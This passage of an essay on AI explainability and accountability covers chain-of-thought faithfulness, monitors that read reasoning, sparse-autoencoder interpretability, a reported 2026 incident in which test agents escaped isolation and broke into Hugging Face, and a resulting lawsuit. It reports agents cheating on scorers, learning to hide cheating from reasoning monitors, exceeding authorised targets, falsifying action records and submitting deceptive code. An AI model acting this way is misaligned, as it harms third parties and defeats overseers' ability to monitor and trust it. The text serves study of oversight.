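The omission does not show that the model deliberately concealed anything, because whatever steers a network towards option C may not affect the process that writes the argument. The rest of the reasoning may also have contributed to the answer, even if the hint was decisive. Omissions are especially hard to interpret when the hint is correct, because the model might have solved the problem properly without using it, in which case the explanation need not mention it. *Lie to Me* cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1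 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

A hint such as "The answer is C" is also so easy to use that a model can follow it without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that more complicated misbehaviour is harder to hide. When they made the forbidden task hard enough that models needed written reasoning to do it, the models could hide what they were doing only with substantial help, such as a strategy written by people.

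A chain of thought can be poor evidence about whether a model is prejudiced but good evidence about whether it is following a complex plan. Prejudice against an applicant is simple enough to affect the answer without appearing in the text, while a plan with 20 steps probably is not. People who want to contest decisions about themselves most need to know about simple influences, such as sex, race or postcode. They would do better with a paired test that changes only one of these facts.

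Written reasoning has proved useful for catching misbehaviour in longer tasks. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model that read an agent's chain of thought caught 95 per cent of the agent's attempts to cheat on certain programming tasks, compared with 60 per cent for one given only the agent's actions and outputs. But when they penalised the agent for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer that trains its models to produce acceptable-looking reasoning can therefore destroy the evidence it would need after an accident.

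Some computation leaves no trace in the chain of thought even without such training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had models answer after a run of meaningless filler tokens instead of written reasoning. Each extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on the multiplication problems, where it scored 98.5 per cent without filler and 100 per cent with it. These results mean that a clean chain of thought cannot be treated as a complete record of a model's reasoning. They do not show that a model can plan a long deception this way, because the problems were short and had definite answers.

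Newer, more practical tests check whether a reader could tell from the reasoning what the model was doing, a property researchers call monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test. The first, like the hint studies, changes the input and checks whether a reader can see the corresponding change in the reasoning. The second sets a problem that can be solved in only a few ways and checks whether the reader can identify the one the model used. In the third, the researchers know in advance that the output has a certain property, and the reader looks for evidence that it influenced the decision. The model tested, which generates text differently from ordinary language models, did about as well as a comparable ordinary model, although it wrote less reasoning.

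### Tracing a sum through the network

If the words are unreliable, researchers can try to read the network. Deep Dream had strengthened one unit at a time, but in a language model a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In the 2020s researchers instead looked for "features", patterns of activity across many units that tend to stand for one thing, such as a city or a bug in a program. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds the activity x at some point in the network as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

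x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, each a is how strongly that pattern is active, and b is a constant. Training finds the list by minimising

(size of the error)² + λ × (sum of the a's)

The second term adds a penalty for every active pattern, so most of the a's are zero for any given text. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

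A list of active features still doesn't show how the model gets from question to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million features, then calculated, for one prompt at a time, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

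The researchers also gave the model the sum 36 + 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out only the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the first route puts the total somewhere from 88 to 97, say, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

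Asked how it had added two numbers, a language model described carrying the 1. Schools teach this method and it gives the right answer, so a teacher would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The model's training text included many descriptions of carrying the 1, and the model produced another. It learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to predict answers, and it apparently cannot report the method it learned. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the case is evidence about reasons requested afterwards. A model that wrote out the carrying before it answered might actually use that method.

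The mismatch is harmless when a model is adding numbers, but the same thing could happen when it assesses a loan. The model might have learned one set of associations from past lending decisions, and learned from banking textbooks a different, more respectable way to describe how lenders decide.

### How much of a model this explains

Nobody has a figure for how much of a large model's behaviour these methods explain, and the closest available figures are low. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tracing gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. In a companion paper about a smaller model, the substitute model built from features predicted the same next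 token as the original about half the time.

Other groups tested whether the features were useful, with discouraging results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful requests. Lewis Smith and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a plain weighted sum of the network's activity did better, and that the team had decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 100 data sets the same year and found that the features had no consistent advantage.

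In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a version of the scrambled-network test that had exposed problems with saliency maps. They fitted autoencoders to language models with random weights. The resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, although a random network has learned nothing. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing the random starting point each time, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features matched. It is hard to call a feature part of the model's reasoning if a second training run would not have found it.

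These results cast the most doubt on the labels researchers attach to features. They cast less doubt on the Dallas experiment, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect. Such an intervention would be good evidence in a dispute about a single decision, if somebody had the access and time to do it.

Developers have also used such tools to look for a single suspicious state instead of tracing a whole answer. According to a commentary by Akulakov, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which a readout of the network's internal state included a reference to fooling an automatic checker, but the written reasoning did not. A readout in words is also a post-hoc explanation, so it needs the same tests as any other.

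### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

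OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, examine what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based mainly on about 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' original chains of thought.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate flags that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, yet they kept working for days. Their written reasoning shows that they continued because they had wrongly concluded, from a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope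 of learning how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In overlapping categories, the software found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 a wish to help other agents. The reasoning also rules out an innocent misunderstanding in at least some cases, since one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

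There are reasons to believe these texts. They match what the agents did and told one another. The work was also long and intricate enough that a model probably needed to write down its reasoning. And although many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be a by-product of OpenAI's effort to avoid training on chains of thought.

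The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators acknowledged that these AI analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the attacking agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Greenblatt listed among the worst examples a malicious code change that an agent had submitted with a misleading description. The first AI analyst to report that episode did not make clear that it was deceptive. Agents also faked tool results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

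The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore could not tell fresh agents that the scorer ignored transcripts and see whether those agents still attacked, which would have been the equivalent of deleting the applicant's debt. They inferred the purposes they report from text and conduct, much as a court infers a human defendant's motives.

All of this was possible without understanding the network, but it required readable reasoning, which OpenAI supplied voluntarily. A purpose such as learning about the scorer explains the models' choice of target, but not why they persisted so far beyond their instructions when they could not succeed honestly. That persistence presumably comes from their training, which the investigation did not cover.

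### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta's central argument is that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed way without proper oversight. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

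The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the practices.

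These claims concern people's conduct, so a court has to establish what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier incidents, what barriers and monitoring they set up, and what the company told the public. It can do that from incident logs, internal messages and witnesses. The agents' motives matter much less than they did to the METR investigation. If an agent had attacked Hugging Face out of curiosity, it would have done the same damage, and the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have contained it.

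This is also a practical reply to Matthias's responsibility gap. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its agents would target Hugging Face or how they would get in. But the state only needs to show that OpenAI had good reason to expect agents to escape their limits and cause harm, not that anyone foresaw those details. Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI's presentation on the incident, agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A court can ask when the company's staff learned of this and what they did about it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a failure "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who designed the training, set the permissions and approved the use of the system.

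OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim that every major laboratory had identified the challenge could help the state, because it makes the danger easier to call foreseeable. It could also help OpenAI if it shows that the company took as much care as anyone else in the industry.

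Opacity could become more important if the state wins and a judge has to decide what OpenAI must change. A court can order stricter isolation, better monitoring and fuller disclosure, and inspectors can check these without looking inside a model. But ordering the company to remove whatever makes its models keep cheating would be useless unless someone can identify the cause, or at least devise a test that shows it is gone.
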